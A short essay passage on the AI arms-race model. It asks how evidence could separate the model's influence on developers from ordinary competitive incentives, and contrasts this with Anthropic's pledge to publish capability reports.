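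If an investigator found that developers test less whenever a rival catches up, this would be evidence that the race model is accurate. It would not be evidence that the model influenced anyone, because developers who have never heard of it face the same incentives. Commercial motives or impatience would also produce this pattern.

Influence would show in conduct that incentives alone don't produce. In the model, a race is safest when no team knows how capable any of them is, so a developer persuaded by this result would hesitate to publish its capabilities. Anthropic promises detailed public reports on its AI models every three to six months. It wants evidence of safety to be visible so that rivals can match it, a reasonable aim that the model leaves out. But giving that evidence also requires describing what its AI models can do.
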